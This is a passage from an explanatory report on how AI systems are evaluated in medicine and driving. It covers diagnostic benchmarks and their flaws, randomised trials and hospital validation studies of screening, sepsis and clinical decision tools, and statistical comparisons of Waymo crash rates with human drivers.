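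The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they also leave out many patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that all of them come from patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The set excludes people who went straight to intensive care. It also excludes patients the doctors sent home, so it can't show how often the program would raise a false alarm about a healthy person, or whether it would spot one dangerous headache among hundreds of harmless ones.

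The answer key also contains errors. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate, the test would mark a correct diagnosis wrong in nearly one case in five and give credit for repeating the hospital's mistake. The true rate may be lower, since the reviewers might have started with the records that looked doubtful. But when the best models score about 85%, results based on an answer key with this many errors no longer reliably show which model is better.

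### Emergency patients in Boston

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on patients from the hospital's emergency department. They compared its diagnoses with physicians' at three stages, from triage, when staff decide who needs care first, to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). M3 Global Research reports that the test covered 76 patients and used o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Other accounts, such as epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), call the model o1, the name of the finished version.

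Hoodline's *Boston’s New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026) reports that at triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of patients (about 51), compared with about 55% (42) and 50% (38) for the two physicians. The nine-patient lead over the better physician is encouraging, but luck could account for a good part of it in a sample this small, and two doctors are too few to represent the profession. The gap shrank as the charts gained more information, so the model helped most when information was scarcest.

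Unlike the cases in the Microsoft test, these charts were never published, so the model can't have learned the answers from a journal. However, the physicians were giving second opinions from text, whereas a doctor in the emergency department can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, or press on the abdomen and watch for a wince. The study therefore measures how well the model reads a chart after a nurse or doctor has decided which symptoms to record.

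The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) also compares the model with hundreds of physicians in five experiments using written cases. It claims "superhuman" abilities in all five and calls for trials that follow patients forward in time. *Science* published the work under the plainer title *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The model is now two years old, and the Microsoft results suggest that a current one would do better on the same charts, although only a rerun could confirm this.

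### Tests that AI models fail

In a study published in *Emergency Radiology* in October 2026, GPT-5 reportedly missed 83 of 170 wrist fractures on X-rays, a sensitivity of 51%. The same model solved nearly four-fifths of the difficult journal cases by itself. With 170 fractures the margin of error is about eight points, so chance can't explain such a low figure. The two results are compatible because the Microsoft test is written. When GPT-5 ordered a scan there, the gatekeeper described the findings in words, so a radiologist had already interpreted the scan. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, and its result doesn't apply to programs built specifically to find fractures or to later general-purpose models.

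MedGuard is a set of 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, resilience, robustness and truthfulness in medicine. Some test whether a model corrects a false statement or agrees with the user. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that 16 models all did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on these questions. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and on average scored higher than the four models chosen for comparison. Telling the models to behave safely brought only small and inconsistent improvements. The university doesn't name the models, so it is hard to judge how far the results apply to the newest ones.

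The worst MedGuard scores were for race equity, with an average of 0.11 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. The researchers changed only a patient's race or ethnicity and checked whether the model's prediction of the risk of death or the cost of care stayed the same. A model can fail this test without any systematic bias. For example, if a question had five versions and a model gave its usual answer 80% of the time regardless of race, it would give that answer to all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Risk estimates that change for no medical reason make care unreliable whatever the cause, but random variation and prejudice need different remedies.

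Consumer chatbots have had trouble with triage too. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health service 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it understated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within about a day, to see a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to become less urgent when a friend or relative in the case description played down the symptoms.

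It is disputed how much of this was the chatbot's fault. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) reports a partial repeat with five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models often failed when they had to pick one of four lettered options and couldn't ask questions. When the same cases were written as ordinary messages from a patient, correct triage of an asthma attack rose from 48% to 80%, and every model recognised diabetic ketoacidosis every time. The repeat had only 17 scenarios and did not include ChatGPT Health itself, so it can't show that the product wasn't at fault. Tidy case summaries can make a model look better than it is, and these results suggest that the exam format can make it look worse.

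### When members of the public use the models

In an Oxford-led trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults one of ten medical scenarios each time. They asked participants what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

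Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Most of the models' knowledge didn't reach the participants, who left out important symptoms and often didn't pick the right condition when a model mentioned it among several. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one got advice from the model to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

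Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with patients simulated by a language model, and found that the results did not predict how real people would fare. This matters for the Microsoft test, because its gatekeeper answers every specific question promptly, in clinical language, and never forgets details such as when the pain started. All three models in the trial date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher score on written cases wouldn't show that they do. Only studies with people can show that, and some have begun. According to Inc. Russia, Google and Beth Israel have tried a system called AMIE in real urgent-care visits, with doctors watching.

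### What else separates a score from an error rate

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include the answers to a test. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published all 304 of Microsoft's difficult cases by 2025. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases apart because many of them appeared after the models' training data ended. This precaution gets weaker with each new model. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, could have been trained on cases published too late for o3. Its results don't look like memorisation, though. On its own it scored seven points lower than the older GPT-5, and it did just as well on emergency records, which come from a database that researchers need permission to use.

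Most scores also give every mistake the same weight. On Microsoft's five-point scale, a 3 can mean that the program named the right kind of disease but the wrong cause, while a 1 means that following the diagnosis would probably harm the patient. Each counts as one wrong answer, so two programs with the same score could harm very different numbers of patients.

The 2025 version of Microsoft's test included no healthy people or mild illnesses, and the researchers said it was unclear how the system would do on routine cases or how often it would give false positives, according to Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*. A doctor who assumed that every patient had something rare would do well on journal cases but order many unnecessary biopsies in general practice. The test also exaggerates human error, because doctors who score 36% on the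 strangest cases in a leading journal are right far more often in an ordinary week.

### Capability and consistency

A single score doesn't show whether a program would give the same answer if it ran the same case again. For example, two programs could both score 80% on 100 cases, but the first always gets the same 80 right, while the second has an 80% chance of getting each case right on each run. If a hospital ran every case five times, the first would be right all five times on 80 cases, and the second on only about 33.

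A hospital could improve the second program by running it five times on each case and taking the majority answer, which would be right at least 94% of the time. Repetition wouldn't improve the first program, but if the 20 cases it gets wrong have something in common, doctors can learn to recognize them and handle them without it. A hospital that knows only the 80% accuracy figure can't tell which of the two programs it has bought.

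In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on safety engineering to split reliability into four parts: whether an AI agent behaves the same way each time, whether it can handle small changes to its task, whether its confidence predicts its failures, and how bad the failures are. They tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The tasks were general research questions and customer service, so the exact numbers don't carry over to medicine, but there is no obvious reason why medicine would be easier.

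Small error rates also add up over a long job. Suppose a program makes the right decision 95% of the time, and looking after one patient takes 20 decisions about tests, drugs and doses. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So almost two in three patients would face at least one error. To get every decision right for 95% of patients, the program would need to be right 99.74% of the time, or wrong about once in 390 decisions.

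Real errors are rarely independent. A wrong diagnosis at the second step makes a wrong prescription at the tenth more likely, so errors are concentrated in fewer patients, and more than 36% will get through without one. Those who do experience errors will be in greater danger, because they will experience several. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a nurse or a later blood test will catch a mistake before it does harm.

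METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has measured how the required success rate affects the length of task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In METR's first estimates, from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50% horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes.

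METR has since revised its method and tested newer models, which can do much longer tasks. But even an 80% success rate means one failure in every five attempts, far too many for a program that sets drug doses. If the two curves from 2025 held up to 99% success, each model would reach that rate only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. This extrapolation is very rough, and a 99% success rate would still be poor for tasks where a mistake can kill someone.

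## Clinical trials and hospital validation studies

A program that does well on written cases may still make no difference to patients. In the Oxford-led trial, members of the public benefited little from models that could usually produce the right answer. Doctors can also ignore good advice or follow bad advice. To find out how a program affects patients, researchers have to give it to some clinicians and not others, then compare the results.

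The way a hospital chooses who gets a new AI program can distort a test of whether it helps patients. If the hospital offers the program to its keenest doctors first and their patients do better, the doctors may be the reason. If it switches the program on in March and compares spring with winter, it may only be measuring the end of the flu season. Random assignment deals with both problems because it makes the groups alike except for chance differences, even in respects that nobody recorded, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

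Most trials of medical AI compare clinicians who have an AI program with clinicians who don't. They therefore measure the effect of the program's advice, which depends on how clinicians react to it, and seldom measure the program's error rate when it acts alone. That rate usually comes from validation studies, in which researchers run a program on real patients' data without randomising anyone and compare its output with what happened to the patients.

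### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a program could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to AI-supported reading, as Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

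In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, but a radiologist read every examination, so the trial can't show how many cancers the program would have found alone.

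The AI group needed 44% less reading work, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 women. A 44% cut leaves 112, so only about 12 women in 100 had a second reader.

Radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial. In that analysis, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. Radiologists recalled slightly more women for further tests with AI (2.2% against 2.0%), but the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Over the whole trial, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

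Screening can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her final screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
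| Both together, per 1,000 women | about 8.0 | about 6.8 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Most trials are designed to show that a new method is better, but a program that saves nearly half the reading work would be worth having even if it only matched double reading. Because no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method could be before they would reject it, then try to rule out a difference that large.

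In MASAI, this margin was 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI passed narrowly, because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for reducing the workload. A 20% rise would be 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 350 in a programme that screens a million.

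The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. If 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer, screening with 80.5% sensitivity finds 6.4 of the cancers and screening with 73.8% sensitivity finds 5.9, a difference of about half a cancer per 1,000 women. But screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, nearly three times that difference. The total number of cancers diagnosed also differed, at about 8.0 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the totals nearly equal.

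If all the extra cancers found with AI would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by 0.2. Some of the other extra cancers probably would have appeared later, in which case finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms, so the women would have had treatment they didn't need (overdiagnosis). Chance may also explain some of the gap. The European panel argues that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. If the panel is right, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in later rounds. MASAI has not shown that AI saves lives, which would take much longer to measure.

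The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the follow-up study.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* is a validation study of Google's mammogram-reading program in Britain's National Health Service. Reading 115,973 old mammograms by itself, the program had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are far below MASAI's, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave more time for cancers to appear and count as misses. The program's specificity was 94.3% and the radiologist's was 95.2%, so the program would have raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers still called its specificity non-inferior because the difference was within the 5% margin they had set.

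### Diabetic eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage is not treated in time. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that screens for this damage without a doctor and is made by a company Abràmoff founded. Staff at ten American primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes, and the program sorted them into those who should see an eye specialist and those who could wait a year. It caught 87% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

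This study is one of the few that directly measure AI acting alone, but it didn't compare the program's accuracy with that of doctors. Researchers checked its results against the judgments of experts who had more detailed images, and it had to beat fixed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. A program that misses one case in eight can still be useful because many people with diabetes never have the examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group had the examination, compared with 22% of those given a referral.

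Conditions in ordinary clinics can be much worse than in trials. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in Thai clinics use a similar program from Google, which rejected 21% of the photographs as too poor to judge. Some rooms weren't dark enough to take good ones. The program's accuracy on good photographs didn't help the patients whose photographs it rejected.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

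When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, then talk the caller through chest compressions until help arrives. In Copenhagen, a program analysed the calls and estimated, second by second, the chance of a cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program processed 169,049 calls over 16 months, including 1,110 about cardiac arrests. It identified 85.0% of the cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

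The randomised part of the study tested whether the program helped the dispatchers. Each time the program suspected a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an alert or not. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 confirmed cardiac arrests with an alert and 90.5% of the 336 without one. The margin of error on that difference is about four percentage points either way, so the alerts may have helped a little or not at all. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise a cardiac arrest in both groups.

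False alarms may be one reason. The program's specificity was 97.4%, compared with 99.6% for the dispatchers. Nearly 168,000 of the calls weren't about a cardiac arrest, so the program raised about 4,400 false alarms, against roughly 940 correct ones. Only 18% of its alerts were right, compared with 56% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Acting on every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. A city could reasonably accept that trade, but a dispatcher who has just seen several false alarms might not trust the next alert.

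The trial also had little room to show an improvement, because it included only cardiac arrests that the program had detected, and dispatchers recognised more than nine in ten of those without help. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial's size around a gain of ten percentage points, which would have required a recognition rate above 100%.

The program was also out of action for a quarter of all calls, and its 85% sensitivity excludes those calls. If cardiac arrests were equally common in the calls it processed and those it didn't, it caught only about 64% of them overall (0.85 × 0.75), fewer than the dispatchers did.

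### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, built a program that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021.

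The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The program missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Alerts could have helped most with sepsis patients who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, but the program identified only 183 of them.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, on the reasons for the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are unreliable, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics.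 The program had therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, because an alert at that point would have been too late to be useful.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and the old one's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers set the cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new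 version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

This is a clear improvement, but hospital staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the program's scores are unreliable until then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the program's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

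The definition of sepsis is still a problem because it includes only patients for whom doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised are therefore counted as not having it. An alert can also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no sign that this had raised the number of recorded cases. They didn't test whether the new version prevents deaths. By August 2025, it was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

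### Language models in live care

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who train for about four years, treat most patients without a doctor. In 2025, it gave some of them AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice. A red warning means a serious problem, and the officer has to acknowledge it but can overrule it.

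*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. It prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that officers without it made such an error in about a third of visits. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

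Because the physicians saw only the notes, they couldn't easily tell better care from better record-keeping. A tool that prompts officers to record more symptoms will make their work look more thorough, whether or not patients benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

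A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. These affected 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the AI group had about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have had no effect. A panel of Kenyan physicians again rated the AI group's notes more highly, so the tool would have seemed clearly successful if the trial had assessed only the notes.

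Several things may explain this. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure in either group, so most would have recovered whatever the officer did. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. But officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. In the earlier study, Penda had coached officers and shown them how they ranked against colleagues in responding to warnings, but the trial added no such incentives.

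The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

Individual cases can still be persuasive. Michigan Public describes a Penda clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in a baby's heartbeat and credits the tool with making sure she didn't miss it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Catching one such defect in several thousand visits could matter enormously to a few families without changing the trial's result.

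Hospitals have begun to test AI models that draft entire radiology reports. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that researchers at Northwestern University put one into live use for X-rays, and it made writing reports 15.5% more efficient with no loss of accuracy. *GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* describes what appears to be the same study, in which experienced radiologists rated reports without knowing which ones AI had drafted. They found similar numbers and kinds of errors in the AI-drafted reports and the others.

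A later evaluation claims that AI drafts also make reports more accurate. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, describes tests of Aidoc's First Read on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for X-rays. Yesil doesn't name the study's funder or describe its design, and the percentages mean little without the starting rates. A 45% cut could take discrepancies from 20% of reports to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%. A discrepancy is also a disagreement between readings, so it doesn't always mean that the radiologist who wrote the report was wrong.

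First Read was still investigational in mid-2026, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting*. The US Food and Drug Administration had given it "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but isn't approval. The status covers chest X-rays, but the larger reported gain is for CT.

### Rare harms, software updates and other hospitals

Even a large trial is too small to rule out rare harms. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool among the 4,693 patients in the Penda trial. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,560. Penda's clinics see over 1,000 patients a day, so if every officer used the tool, that rate would mean about four serious harms a week. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and they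 decided not to extend the trial to that size.

Software also changes faster than researchers can run trials. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its interval cancer results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares this version with version 2.1 on the same cancers. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so more of them would have had a second reader under MASAI's rules. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. This update looks safe, but MASAI's results can't establish that, and the next update might not be. People change as well. Penda's officers learned to avoid red warnings during the first study, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could erode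 clinicians' skills.

A program can also perform differently in a hospital unlike the trial sites. When Google's mammography system ran on live cases at 12 British sites, without affecting care, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its cut-off. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new Epic model needed a cut-off of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Using Emory's cut-off at Michigan would have missed many more patients. The first version of Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

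The human benchmark also varies between places. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback, so the tool may have had fewer errors to prevent than it would in a less organised clinic. MASAI compared AI support with two radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate, but a program that matched two Swedish radiologists might improve on normal care.

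## Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles. Researchers can't randomly assign a city's journeys to machines and human drivers, so they compare the taxis' crash rate with that of people driving on similar roads. The result depends heavily on how they match the taxis' driving with human driving.

### How the comparison works

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but its competitors mostly don't. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which has since stopped running driverless cars, and 10 involving cars from Zoox. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company without its mileage, so their results apply only to Waymo.

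A driverless fleet's crash rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate it is compared with has to count vehicles too, rather than crashes. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo's safety page, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's rate with 1.9 makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

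Comparisons with human drivers also need to account for place and road type. Teoh and colleagues took human crashes from state police databases for the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and human mileage from federal estimates for the same areas. They removed freeways from both because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the study. Waymo's researchers also give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most.

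Teoh and colleagues accounted for crashes that people don't report by dropping Waymo's minor incidents. Waymo's researchers instead keep every crash with an alleged injury and raise the human crash rate. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers divide the reported human rate by 0.68, which increases it by 47%.

### The IIHS result and its margin of error

Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

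The human count is so large that nearly all the random error comes from the 64 Waymo crashes. For a count of x, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

ratio × e^(±1.96/√x)

With x = 64, the exponent is 0.245, so the interval runs from 0.32 / 1.28 to 0.32 × 1.28, or 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo therefore had 60% to 75% fewer crashes, if chance is the only source of error.

Rates are crashes per million miles. The table uses the same formula for each city, but the formula is rough for counts as small as those in Los Angeles and Austin.

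| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 83% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 36% to 87% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 56% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 74% lower to four times as high |

The Austin result is almost worthless. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 1.9 crashes there, and it had two.

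San Francisco's 35% probably understates the difference. Waymo drove mostly in the city, where crowded streets tend to have more crashes per mile, but the human figure covers a wider area around the bay, including Oakland. The federal estimate of human mileage in the area also jumped by 29% between 2023 and 2024, which lowered the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the jump came from an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage.

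The confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in deciding which incidents a person would have reported. The researchers had only the companies' written descriptions, which were often vague and partly blacked out. They were sure that people would have reported 25 of the 64 crashes, and they labeled the other 39 "maybe". Leaving out the maybes would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. The researchers also rejected 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. Waymo's rate would reach the human rate only if 139 of these, or 45%, should have been counted.

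The reports also allow a rough check on these judgements. Police had some involvement in 16% of the incidents that the researchers rejected across all companies. Adding back 16% of Waymo's 308 rejected incidents would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million, still 44% below the human rate.

### Waymo's own figures

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The study is Waymo's own and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's crash rate was significantly lower than the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The biggest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96% lower (95%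 interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

The company has since updated the numbers several times. Waymo (2026) covered 220 million miles through March, and the company's safety page now covers 271.3 million miles through June. The page reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

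That last percentage is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count could also rise later, because Waymo needs the police report to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

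Waymo's taxis have a different mix of injury crashes from human drivers. They had 15 at intersections, against 404 expected, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, against 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up nearly half of their injury crashes. The IIHS data suggest that this is because a careful driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over the driver behind. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one but statistically compatible with no difference. It is still sensible to count crashes regardless of fault, since a taxi that brakes for no reason can cause another car to hit it.

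Teoh and colleagues and Waymo found similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, but they started from different human crash rates. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the busy streets that its taxis use. Waymo's method also gives a higher rate for its own cars (0.67 against 0.28), because it counts minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues excluded.

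The comparison least favourable to Waymo sets its own count of its injury crashes against the IIHS figure for people. The periods differ slightly and the comparison is unfair to the taxis, but their rate is still 55% lower (0.67 against 1.49). The taxis have the lower rate whichever method is used, though the size of the gap varies.

### Fatal crashes

Neither source can yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless Waymo cars, while 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes in the same areas, a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over Waymo's 50 million miles, and in none about a third of the time.

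Over 271 million miles, the same human rate gives about six fatal crashes. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and doesn't publish them separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. That category contains about three crashes, so at most three were fatal, assuming no fatal case is among the unknowns. The exact number matters because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over this distance only 0.25% of the time, but three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the number, and a small count is no reason to withhold it.

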